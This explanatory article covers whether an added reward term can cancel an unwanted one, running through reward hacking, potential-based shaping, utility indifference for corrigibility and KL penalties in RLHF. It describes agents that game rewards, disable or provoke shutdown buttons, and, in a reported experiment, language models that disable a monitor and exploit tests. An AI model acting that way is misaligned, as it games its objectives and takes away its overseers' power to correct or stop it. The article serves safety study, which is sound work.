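# Can an unwanted objective term be cancelled by adding an offsetting one?

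## What does it mean to cancel part of an objective?

In machine learning, an objective is the quantity that training pushes a system to maximise. (Some methods minimise a loss instead, which is the same arithmetic with the signs flipped.) Most objectives are sums of terms, each multiplied by a weight that sets how much it counts. Sometimes a term rewards behaviour nobody wants, such as padding an answer to make it look thorough. Removing that term is the obvious fix, but developers often keep it and add an offsetting term that pushes the other way, hoping the two cancel.

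*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes an objective of this kind, used to train a small language model that answers questions by running searches. Its five terms were credit for a correct answer, credit for an answer supported by the retrieved text, and penalties for running many searches, repeating a search and garbling the search command. The last four counted whether or not the answer was right, and they were easier to do well on than the first. Between steps 500 and 1,000 of training, the model's accuracy on held-out questions fell from about 26.8% to about 19.9%, while its training score rose to about 0.50.

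A system's policy is the rule it uses to choose its actions or answers. In reinforcement learning, the system tries things and receives a number called a reward for each, and training shifts the policy towards whatever scored well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat, where the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise, and the policy is the rule for switching the heater on and off. This reward is close to what the owner wants. Nobody can write down what the owner of a chatbot wants, so training uses a measurable stand-in, the proxy reward, in place of the true reward.

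*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) includes a simple test that shows the gap between a true reward and a proxy reward. A model answers multiple-choice questions, some of which come with a hint. The true reward is 1 for the correct answer. When there is a hint, the proxy reward is 1 for the hinted answer, so a wrong hint makes the wrong answer worth 1 and the correct answer worth 0. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that leave the true reward unchanged or lower it. The term covers more than outright cheating; the forum post *a quick list of reward hacking interventions* also counts sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear.

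Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind the first successful chat assistants, has three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect people's choices between pairs of answers to the same prompt and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by scoring each answer. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. The score is a proxy, and Lambert mentions that optimizing it too hard can produce the familiar verbose, confident-sounding answers that score well but are no more helpful than before.

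### An incentive is a difference

Suppose a reward model added 100 points to every answer it scored. The best policy would be the same as before. A policy's expected reward on a prompt is the probability of each possible answer times that answer's reward, summed over all the answers. The probabilities add up to 1, so a constant c on every reward raises the total by c whatever the policy is. Gaps between answers do make a difference. If a policy moves a probability p from answer Y to answer X, its expected reward changes by

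p × (r(X) − r(Y)),

and the general level of the rewards has dropped out. An incentive to give X instead of Y is just that difference, r(X) − r(Y).

Reward models have the same property built in. The usual kind turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer, P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Equal scores give 50%, and a 2-point lead for the first answer gives 88%. Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score does not change P. The textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) applies the same comparison of two scores to diffusion models, which many image generators use.

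Whether a reward term counts as constant depends on its total over a whole episode. In standard RLHF, an episode is one prompt and one answer, so a fixed reward is added once, whatever the system does. When a system acts over many steps, a fixed positive reward per step gives it an incentive to keep going. CartPole, a standard exercise in which a program balances a pole on a moving cart, relies on this incentive by giving a reward of 1 for every step until the pole tips too far or the cart leaves its track.

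An offsetting term cancels an unwanted one when the two add up to the same number for every answer the system could give to a given prompt. That number doesn't have to be zero, because a reward that is the same for every answer favours none of them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes the limiting case, a reward of zero everywhere, which is consistent with any policy.

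### Removed, cancelled, weakened or masked

The proxy reward for an answer can be written as q + b, where q is the answer's true quality and b is an unintended bonus. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, uses nearly the same form, a weighted mix of true acceptability and a spurious feature that happened to correlate with people's choices. An offsetting term subtracts some amount o from each answer's reward, which leaves q + b − o. The residual, b − o, is what remains of the unwanted term. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines a "reward gap" for each action as proxy reward minus true reward. That gap is b before the offsetting term is added and the residual afterwards.

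Removing the term means that training no longer computes b, or gives it a weight of zero, so the objective is just q. In a hand-written reward like Verma's, each term is a line of code that a developer can delete or change. Removing b from a reward model is harder because the neural network mixes it with q and outputs only one number. This difficulty is a large part of why developers use offsets.

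Verma's own fix partly removed the four behavioural terms by multiplying them by a factor that is 0 when the answer is entirely wrong and rises to 0.73 when it is perfect. An entirely wrong answer could therefore no longer earn points for behaviour. Verma reports that the hacking stopped, and argues that new weights would only have moved the exploit, because a plain sum always makes some mix of behavioural points available without a correct answer. The reported result comes from one project, but the argument doesn't depend on its particular runs.

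Exact cancellation leaves b in the objective but makes the residual the same for every answer in every situation. This is always possible in principle. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) note that any true reward can be written as the proxy plus a correction, and they train a neural network to learn the correction from people's comparisons of different behaviours. The correction must be able to vary with everything the system might do, and finding it requires finding out where the proxy is wrong. However, they note that correcting a few cases may be enough to restore good behaviour. An exact offset gives the same training target as removing b as long as the two terms stay matched, but later retraining the reward model or changing one of the weights can break the match.

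An offset can also weaken the term without cancelling it. If padding adds 3 points and the offset subtracts 2, padding still adds 1. Whether 1 is small enough depends on the other terms in the objective and on how strongly training optimises it. Gans shows that as optimisation gets more aggressive, the spurious part of a reward can come to dominate which answers a system gives, so a small residual can still do harm.

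Masking is harder to spot because the unwanted behaviour disappears where developers measure it, while the objective, or the trained model, still favours it elsewhere. A single offset can weaken the incentive between one pair of answers and mask it between another pair, as an example with four made-up answers can show.

### Four answers and a length penalty

Suppose a reward model gives answers a bonus for looking thorough. Short answers get no bonus, long answers get some, and long answers with little content get the most because they are nearly all padding. The developers notice that answers are getting longer and subtract 2λ from the reward for every long answer, where λ is the penalty weight.

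| Answer | Quality q | Bonus b | Proxy q + b | With penalty, λ = 0.5 | With penalty, λ = 1 | With penalty, λ = 1.5 | b removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: good, short | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B: good, long | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C: poor, long | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D: poor, short | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a penalty, B and C tie at 3, so training does not favor the good one. At λ = 1, most of the checks a developer would think to run give good results. A has the top score, so the best policy gives short, good answers. The penalty of 2 equals the average bonus on long answers, and long and short answers both average 1 point, so a test for a leftover preference for length would find none. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* measures misalignment as the average size of the reward gap over what the policy does.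 That measure would also fall to zero, because the policy gives only A, which has no residual.

B and C still tie. The difference between them is

(2 + 1 − 2λ) − (0 + 3 − 2λ) = 0,

and λ has dropped out, so they tie at every penalty weight. While A is available this does no harm. But suppose a user wants a full walk-through of a tax form and only a long answer will do. The choice is then between B and C, and the objective is indifferent between the good walk-through and the padded one. Or suppose the question is too hard for the system, which leaves C and D. At λ = 1 the poor long answer beats the poor short one by a point, so padding still pays in exactly the cases where the system has nothing useful to offer. The developers, looking at shorter answers and a clean length test, would see neither problem.

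A heavier penalty doesn't fix this. At λ = 1.5 the incentive to pad a poor answer is gone, but B also drops to 0, so a good long answer scores no higher than a poor short one. Above 1.5, D scores higher than B. This is a small example of "length canceling quality", which *SCOPE-RL* (2026), a paper describing a method for training models to reason, lists among the failures of adding reward terms together. The penalty has itself become an unwanted term, a risk that *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) raises about adding any component to a reward.

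This is because the offset depends only on length, and length does not determine the bonus. B and C are equally long, but B has a bonus of 1 and C has a bonus of 3. To cancel the bonus, the penalty would have to subtract 1 from B and 3 from C, which no rule based on length alone can do, even if it used a curve or a cap instead of a flat charge. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how a simplified score lumps different behaviours together, so that a valid proof and a fabricated argument might get the same mark. Similarly, a length penalty changes the scores of B and C by the same amount.

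Removing b puts B above C by 2, which is the true difference in their quality. Under the reward-model formula, a gap of 2 raises the chance that a person prefers B from 50% to 88%. Removing b also leaves A and B tied at 2. Developers who like short answers for their own sake could add a term for brevity, but it would reflect a preference they actually hold rather than correct for something else.

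The numbers here are rigged, of course, so that length and the bonus come apart. How closely a real reward model's bias follows length is something researchers have to measure, and length is only one of the things they try to offset. The counterweights in use include:

- a KL penalty, which charges a policy for moving away from the model it started as;
- a length correction, which subtracts an estimate of what length alone added to an answer's score;
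- a second reward, which pays for something the first one neglects;
- a cheating penalty, which applies when a monitor or a test catches the system exploiting its reward;
- a fairness penalty, which charges a predictor for treating groups of people differently;
- a debiasing loss, which trains a model against a bias it has already learned.

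## When does an added term cancel another exactly?

The length penalty in the example above could not cancel the bonus, because the bonus varied among answers of the same length. In two well-studied constructions the arithmetic does come out exactly. Reward shaping deals with bonuses for progress towards a goal, and utility indifference deals with an agent's incentive to avoid shutdown. (An agent is a system that chooses actions over many steps.)

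### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. An agent that steers at random may take a very long time to reach a distant goal, and if the only reward comes on arrival, it learns nothing about the route until then. Trainers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, which they call reward shaping. The name comes from a method in psychology that B. F. Skinner used to teach a rat to push a lever, by first rewarding any movement towards it.

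Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres radius around the starting point. Klassen (2016) quotes their diagnosis in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*: "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

Suppose one lap takes 40 steps, of which 20 bring the bicycle nearer to the goal and 20 take it further away. If only the steps nearer are rewarded, with 1 point each, a lap earns 20 points and returns the bicycle to where it started, so it can earn them again. Adding a penalty of 1 point for each step away brings the lap's total to 20 − 20 = 0.

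In Klassen's example, reaching the real goal earns 100 points and every step loses 1. Adding a bonus of 3 for moving in the right direction makes a step forward worth 2 and a step back worth −1, so going forward and back earns 1 point every two steps. With no time limit, an agent can eventually earn more than 100 points this way. Subtracting an extra 3 for each step back cancels the bonus over the pair of steps, which then totals 2 − 4 = −2, the same as two steps without the bonus.

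Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, reproduced the failure on a grid of 20 by 20 squares with the goal in the bottom right corner. They gave the agent a bonus for every move right or down. Over 100 episodes it got worse at reaching the goal, because it had found a loop that paid. In their second test, a version of the CartPole exercise, the same kind of bonus did less damage, because an agent that prolongs the episode to collect bonuses is roughly doing its job. (Only roughly: a perfectly upright pole earned no bonus, so the best policy for the original task was no longer the best policy.)

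### Payments that depend only on where you are

The charge for riding away is a special case of a general rule from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Give every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, where a state is a full description of the agent's situation, such as the bicycle's position and tilt. For a move from state s to state s′, add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

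to the reward. Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much training values later rewards: a point that arrives t steps from now counts as γᵗ points. The theorem says that adding F never changes which policies are optimal. Φ can be a good guess about which states are promising or a terrible one.

The proof is mostly a matter of adding up. Over N steps the added rewards come to

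[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each state's potential appears once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign and the same discount, when it leaves. These pairs cancel, and the sum collapses to

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

If the task never ends and γ is below 1, the first part shrinks to zero, as long as the potentials are bounded. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The added rewards therefore give every policy the same total, so they don't change how the policies rank.

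For tasks that end, the potential of every final state must also be zero, a condition that *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) takes from a 2017 result by Grześ. Otherwise Φ(s_N) is left over as a reward that depends on where the episode ends. A bicycle episode, for example, might end at the goal or in a fall, and a leftover reward for falling close to the goal would be a new incentive.

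The γ in the formula also matters. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent makes a two-step lap, from a far state with potential 0 to a near state with potential 1 and back. Under the simple rule, the step nearer gives a reward of 1 and the step back gives a penalty of 1, which is discounted to 0.9 because it comes a step later. The agent gains 0.1 per lap. Under the formula, the step nearer gives 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 and the step back gives a penalty of 1, again discounted to 0.9, so the agent gains nothing. The equal penalty in the bicycle example therefore cancels exactly only if training does not discount. When training does discount, leaving out γ adds a small reward, (1 − γ)Φ(s), for each state the agent visits, and this reward is larger for states with high potential.

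### What an offset has to look like

Ng and colleagues also proved that any added term without this form changes the optimal policy in at least one environment. The exception is a term that only multiplies the whole reward by a positive number, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged. This result assumes that the designer knows nothing about how the environment responds to actions.

The reason is easiest to see without discounting. If every route between the same two states collected the same total from the added term, that total, measured from a fixed starting state, would be a potential. So if the term doesn't come from a potential, some pair of routes between the same two states must collect different totals, say 3 points apart. If an environment offers only those two routes, and the true reward makes the route with the larger total 2 points worse, the added term makes that route score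 1 point higher overall, and the agent takes the wrong route.

This means that, for an unwanted term b and an offset o, the residual b − o is harmless in every environment only if it equals γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for some Φ, or differs from that only by a rescaling of the true reward. Neither b nor o needs to have that form alone. In the bicycle example, neither the bonus nor the penalty for riding away had it, but together they did. An offset that had the form by itself would leave the unwanted incentive intact, because it could not change what training favours.

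When a chatbot gives one answer to one prompt, the episode is a single step that ends at a potential of zero. F therefore equals −Φ(prompt), which is the same for every answer, as the condition in the previous section requires.

A language model also produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token can count as a step. *Length Value Model* (2026) proposes a potential for this setting that predicts how an answer's length will develop. It would give the model feedback at every token without rewarding short answers as such, so it could not offset a reward model's bias toward long ones.

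*Length Value Model* recommends freezing the predictor during training because the standard guarantee does not directly cover a potential that changes along with the policy. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* cites a 2012 extension by Devlin and Kudenko that does allow changing potentials, but not bonuses that vary freely over time. The potential added on arrival at a state must still match the one subtracted on departure, so that the intermediate terms cancel as before.

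Many practitioners use added terms without this guarantee. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler bonuses that the theorem does not cover, while tests of potential-based shaping have mostly involved grids and other small problems. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that Text2Reward and Eureka, two systems in which a language model writes the reward, do not restrict the model to terms the theorem covers, so a bad reward can change which policy is optimal. The size of the change depends on the kind of bonus. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) distinguishes a bonus for reaching a milestone once, which can change the agent's preferred route but cannot accumulate, from a bonus at every step, which can make stalling worthwhile.

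### A first guess that experience overwrites

Potential-based rewards can help an agent learn even though they never change the optimal policy. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows that they have the same effect as changing the agent's initial Q-values. Many learning algorithms keep a table of these values, which estimate the future reward from taking each action in each state. Wiewiora compared a learner that receives potential-based rewards with one that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to all its Q-values for state s. Given the same experiences, the two make identical updates. They also choose actions with identical probabilities under almost all the usual rules, because those rules depend only on the differences between Q-values in a state, and adding Φ(s) to every Q-value in that state doesn't change those differences.

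The potential is therefore a first guess about how good each state is. Learning corrects it, but a bad guess can slow learning down. Wiewiora notes that if the starting values are too low, the time needed to first find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. Starting values that are too high avoid this, at least when actions have predictable results. The theorem is about the best policy, so a training run that stops early may end with a different one.

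### More room when the environment is known

The necessity result assumes the environment could be any possible one. A designer who knows how the environment works has more options, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* catalogues them. One is to move reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose an action leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal probability, and an unwanted term adds 2 points for X. An offset that subtracts 2 points for Y cancels it on average, since 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.

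The widest class includes any change to the reward that leaves the same set of optimal actions in each state. If padding an answer is 5 points worse than the best alternative, a leftover bonus of 1 for padding doesn't change which action is best. This standard is much easier to meet than exact cancellation, and many working offsets probably meet it at best. But it protects only an agent that finds the optimum. The paper points out that practical training often doesn't, and that it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking of policies.

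Both options also depend on the environment staying the same. If X starts to happen 75% of the time, the offset above leaves 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1 point in favour of the action. The paper proves that wherever the chances of the outcomes differ between training and deployment, a reward equivalent to the true one in training can amount to any reward at all in deployment. An agent trained in a simulator and deployed in the real world faces this kind of change. Potential-based terms avoid this problem because their sum collapses in any environment.

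### Paying an agent what shutdown would cost it

The condition that final states have zero potential leads to the second construction. Suppose an agent receives 1 point per step, with γ = 0.9. Working forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 points, so the agent will delay the end if it can. For this per-step reward to have the potential-based form, every working state needs a potential of −10, since 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1. The end state needs a potential of 0, so the last step must give 0 + 10 = 10 points. The agent's total is then 10 whenever it stops, so it has no reason to prefer stopping late to stopping early.

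*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studies the same problem for agents with goals far more complicated than a wage. An agent is corrigible if it cooperates when its designers try to correct it or turn it off. Most goals give an agent a reason not to cooperate, because it can't pursue them once it is turned off. This unwanted incentive follows from nearly any objective that takes time to pursue, even if nobody wrote it into the objective as a term.

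A designer could add a penalty for blocking the off button. Soares and colleagues object that this gives the agent a reason to look for ways of avoiding shutdown that the penalty's definition misses. They compare it to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread, to compete with the heating coil, when the sensible next step is to fix the design. They want an agent that has no incentive to resist shutdown.

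Another idea is a fixed reward for shutting down. Say a robot expects to earn 10 points if it is still running at the end of the day, and there is a 50% chance that someone presses its off button. It could spend 1 point's worth of effort to disable the button, or the same effort to alarm people, which would raise the chance of a press to 90%. The table gives its expected score for each choice.

| Reward on shutdown | Work normally | Disable the button | Provoke a press |
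|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 9 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9.9 |
| 12 | 11 | 9 | 11.7 |

If the reward is too low, the robot does best by disabling the button, and if it is too high, by provoking a press. Soares and colleagues prove both results in general. They consider the second more serious than it might seem, because an agent that cannot reach its own button could do something harmful to make people press it. With these numbers, any reward between 8 and 10.25 is safe, but only because the robot loses a point for meddling. As that penalty shrinks toward zero, the safe range narrows to exactly 10.

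*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) shows the same need for an exact match in a simulated car factory. The agent earns 2 points for each petrol car until people press a button to stop petrol production, after which it must switch to electric cars. It can divert some of its capacity to lobbying for an earlier or later press. It lobbies for a later press when electric cars are worth 1.5 points each after the press, for an earlier one when they are worth 2.5, and not at all when they are worth exactly 2.

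A shutdown reward that exactly cancels the robot's incentive to disable the button must change when the robot's expected points from staying on change. If the robot comes to expect 30 points from staying on and the reward is still 10, it can expect 20 points from working normally and 29 from disabling the button.

Utility indifference uses an added term to cancel another exactly. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, introduced it with a scenario in which a person is ready to detonate explosives that would destroy an AI if it turned against people. The AI would ordinarily try to seize the explosives first. Armstrong's method changes the AI's utility function so that it expects the same utility whether or not the explosives go off. The designer does not need to understand the rest of the utility function, which may be too complicated for anyone to follow.

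In the version by Soares and colleagues, the agent follows a normal utility function, U_N, unless someone presses the button, and a shutdown utility function, U_S, if someone does. For each action a, the compensation on shutdown is

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a],

where E stands for the expected value. The first part gives the agent what it would have expected without a press. The second takes away what it expects from shutting down. If v_N and v_S are those two expected values and p is the chance of a press, the agent's total is

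(1 − p) × v_N + p × (v_S + v_N − v_S) = v_N,

and p has dropped out.

Suppose shutting down is worth 1 point to the robot before compensation. If it works normally, the compensation is 10 − 1 = 9, and its total is 10 whether or not anyone presses the button. If it disables the button or provokes a press, its total is 9. Disabling the button gained the robot 3.5 points without compensation, but now loses it 1 point, which is the amount deducted for the effort. Without that deduction, the difference would be zero. The robot still shuts down properly when someone presses the button, because by then no action can change f(a).

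*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies the same correction to an agent that changes jobs. A robot at the door of a concert gives wristbands to people who look over 18. Later it works at the bar, where it earns a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. People check its decisions at the door only 1% of the time. Its expected reward is about 0.50 points per guest if it does the door job honestly, and 0.99 if it gives everyone a wristband.

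When the robot changes jobs, the correction subtracts the reward it now expects to earn at the bar and adds the reward it would have expected if it had kept its old goal. Only the occasional penalties for mistakes then matter at the door. These average 1/300 of a point per guest for the honest policy and 1/200 for giving everyone a wristband, so the honest policy scores slightly better. The robot still gets the bar reward in the evening, when it is wanted.

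### What indifference leaves undone

The compensation removes the agent's incentive to change the chance that the button is pressed, but an agent that is merely indifferent to shutdown has no reason to make sure shutdown works. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a building site and writes the software for its heavy machinery. Making the machines stop safely when someone presses the button takes some effort, and the agent will not spend even a little effort on this, however bad the consequences.

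Suppose that including the stopping code lowers the agent's score by 0.01 points, to 9.99. Without the code, a press would lead to a disastrous score of −100 under U_S, but the compensation would rise to 10 + 100 = 110 and bring the total back to 10, so the agent skips the code. Compensation that makes up for any loss on shutdown also makes up for losses that the agent could have prevented. The same reasoning applies when the agent builds a successor or rewrites its own program.

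Another problem is that v_N is the value the agent expects given that nobody presses the button, so before any press it plans as if a press could not happen. In an example from Soares and colleagues, the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses its off button when the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the agent's expected value given no press would be 10, and the compensation would give it 10 after tails as well. The agent therefore builds the arm. A more capable agent might commit itself to destructive behaviour whenever it has bad luck, so that people shut it down. Armstrong and O'Rourke call the general tendency effective disbelief and treat it as a tool, since a designer may want an agent to ignore some events. They recommend it only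 for events whose probability the agent cannot influence, whereas the agent in the coin example can influence whether the button is pressed.

The compensation also has to match the agent's expectations. If it is off by e points, the agent's total becomes v_N + p × e, so changing p, the chance of a press, changes the total by e times as much. In the robot example, compensation that is 2 points too low makes disabling the button worth 2 × 0.5 = 1 point, enough to offset what the robot loses by disabling it. Armstrong and O'Rourke say the calculation must use the agent's own estimates, even where they are wrong, so an overconfident agent needs more compensation than accurate estimates would give. A proof can use a symbol for the estimate, but with a neural network someone has to extract the actual value.

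The timing of the estimate matters too. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version of the added term, which gives the agent the value it would expect once it has reached the state where people can shut it down. The agent then has a reason to avoid that state. Armstrong noticed a related difficulty in 2010: if the agent becomes certain that the button will be pressed, its expected value given no press is zero divided by zero.

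LessWrong's *utility indifference* raises a suspicion about the minus sign in the compensation formula. The formula subtracts the agent's estimate of shutdown utility, so lowering the estimate raises the compensation. As long as the estimate is accurate, the loss in utility cancels the gain in compensation, as it did on the building site. If the agent could lower the estimate without making the actual outcome worse, it would gain.

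Armstrong and O'Rourke observe that when the cancellation is exact, an agent has no reason to keep the corrective reward, because it could delete it without expecting to gain or lose anything. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full expected value of the new reward, which gives the agent a small incentive to keep the correction and would probably still produce the right behaviour.

### Repairs

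Soares and colleagues thought they might fix the coin-toss problem by having the agent reason about what would have happened, instead of what it expects given no press. Armstrong and O'Rourke work out one version for the concert robot, replacing "the guest has a wristband" with "the guest would have a wristband if the robot always checked ID". The robot's actual choices cannot affect whether that is true, so it gains nothing by handing out extra wristbands. However, this gives up some control, because a button can govern the agent only if the agent's behaviour depends on what people actually press.

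The building-site problem looked harder to solve because the balancing causes it. Holtman claims to have solved it with a design that meets all five requirements in *Corrigibility*, including the one about passing on shutdown behaviour. Holtman's agents have an incentive to protect the main parts of their safety layer. The proofs cover a large set of "non-hostile" universes, in which nothing is strong enough to break that layer. Holtman has also described a later case in which an agent satisfies all the requirements but is still less corrigible than anyone would like, so the list of requirements may be incomplete.

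In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) argues that Holtman's cancelling term works only if the model of the world leaves out the agent. Hudson's method instead lets the agent refuse a shutdown or any other update without penalty, so it has no reason to disable a shutdown button. The method then scores every action by what the agent would expect if it refused, whether or not it does, and adds a small bonus for accepting.

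Suppose that going straight to a target is worth 10 if the agent refuses shutdown and 5 if it accepts, because an agent that accepts fails to arrive half the time. A detour to disable the shutdown button is worth 9 in either case. After the transformation, with a bonus of 0.1, going straight scores 10 with refusal and 10.1 with acceptance, while the detour scores 9 and 9.1. The best choice is therefore to go straight and accept shutdown. The bonus can be tiny because it only has to break the tie between refusing and accepting. This works only if the agent is myopic, meaning that it maximises only the score of its next action. Future outcomes affect its choice only through the estimate that produces that score.

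The method still needs that estimate, which Hudson takes from a second output of the same neural network, reasoning that both outputs draw on the same information. It also needs every other way of blocking an update to leave the agent at least slightly worse off. To make agents pass corrigibility on to their successors, Hudson adds a large penalty for creating agents that lack it, which requires a list of the actions that would create such agents.

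Hudson tested the idea in two small grid worlds. In the first, agents with the transformed goal usually behaved as intended, while agents with the alternatives almost never did. In the second, a large fixed reward for accepting updates worked about as well overall as the transformed goal. But agents given that reward often ignored a ripe fruit beside them and went after fruit that would trigger an update, as one would expect if the reward were too large.

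A third experiment gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to. When the models knew they could disable the monitor, they did so 73.4% of the time, compared with 1.0% when the prompt described the transformed goal. They still exploited the tests in about 92% of cases, as expected, since the transformation leaves the original goal in place and changes only how the agent responds to correction. Hudson put the goal in the prompt and did not train the models on it, so the result shows that they can follow such a goal when it is described to them.

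Other proposals avoid balancing one quantity against another. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks several utilities, with the ordinary task last, so that no amount of success at the task can make up for a loss on a utility above it. This removes the need to set a correct exchange rate between them. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes agents that have no preference between longer and shorter runs and compare only outcomes of the same length. Hudson replies that this can hurt performance, and that such agents treat a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as certain.

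Researchers also disagree about whether indifference is the right target. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement that an agent never cause its own shutdown, because an agent about to cause a catastrophe perhaps ought to ask someone to turn it off. An agent with exactly balanced incentives would have no reason to make that request.

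## What does a penalty for straying from the original model do to a flawed reward?

Utility indifference requires someone to calculate how much utility the agent would lose by being shut down and to add back exactly that amount. The standard offset in RLHF requires no such estimate, because it penalizes the policy for moving away from the original model in any direction. The usual reason for this penalty is that developers train the reward model on the original model's answers, so its scores are most reliable for similar answers and may be meaningless for stranger ones.

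### The charge for moving

The charge uses Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a given prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives answer y, and let π₀(y) be the probability under the reference policy, which is the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Then

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) × log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

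summed over all possible answers. If the two policies agree everywhere, the divergence is zero. If the reference gives four answers 25% of the time each and the policy gives two of them 50% of the time each, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. (The logarithm is natural, and the unit is the nat.) An answer that the reference would never give makes the divergence infinite.

Training with a KL penalty maximises

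expected reward − β × KL(π‖π₀),

where β is the penalty weight. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference, and a small one lets it chase the reward.

The best policy for this objective has a simple formula, which takes a few lines to derive. Define

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where r(y) is the reward for answer y, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for the reward in the objective makes the π₀ terms cancel, which leaves

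β log Z − β × KL(π‖π*).

The first part is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π equals π* and makes every other policy score worse, so π* is the best policy.

Each answer's optimal probability is its original probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Each extra point of reward doubles an answer's probability relative to the others at β = 1.44 and quadruples it at β = 0.72.

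Now write the reward as q + b, true quality plus an unwanted bonus. The formula becomes

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(q(y)/β) × exp(b(y)/β).

The bonus remains as a separate factor, and the same β divides both exponents, so raising β weakens the effects of the bonus and of quality in the same proportion. Gans derives a formula of this kind and concludes that developers who must train on a doubtful reward should choose a larger β, which limits the damage by limiting how much the policy changes.

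*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a paper on image generators, considers two outputs that the reference model produces equally often. At the optimum, the ratio of their probabilities is exp((r₁ − r₂)/β), where r₁ and r₂ are their proxy rewards and β is the strength of the penalty. If the proxy reward ranks the worse image higher, the optimal policy produces it more often. A larger β brings the two probabilities closer together but never reverses their order.

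At the optimum, each answer's reward minus its share of the penalty, r(y) − β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)), equals the same constant, β log Z, so the policy cannot gain by shifting probability between answers. The penalty then offsets differences in the whole reward, both the wanted part q and the unwanted bonus b, and it does so only after the policy has moved towards the bonus.

### The four answers again

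The four made-up answers from the length-penalty example have proxy rewards of 2, 3, 3 and 0. Suppose the original model gives each answer 25% of the time.

| β | A: good, short | B: good, long | C: poor, long | D: poor, short | Mean quality | Mean quality with b removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2.89 | 23% | 33% | 33% | 12% | 1.12 | 1.33 |
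| 1.44 | 19% | 38% | 38% | 5% | 1.14 | 1.60 |
| 0.72 | 11% | 44% | 44% | 1% | 1.10 | 1.88 |
| Near zero | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1.00 | 2.00 |

As the penalty weakens, mean quality rises slightly to a maximum of 8/7, or about 1.14, at β = 1.44, then falls back to where it started. With the bonus removed, mean quality is 1.60 at the same β and keeps rising as the penalty weakens further. B and C have equal probabilities in every row because they have the same proxy reward and reference probability.

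The bonus lowers mean quality because it raises the weight of poor answers more than that of good ones. At β = 1.44, each bonus point doubles an answer's weight. The bonus therefore multiplies the weight of good answers by an average of (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 and that of poor answers by an average of (8 + 1)/2 = 4.5, which triples the weight of poor answers relative to good ones. If the two averages were equal, the policy would still produce more of whatever earned the bonus, but the mean quality of its answers would be the same as without the bonus.

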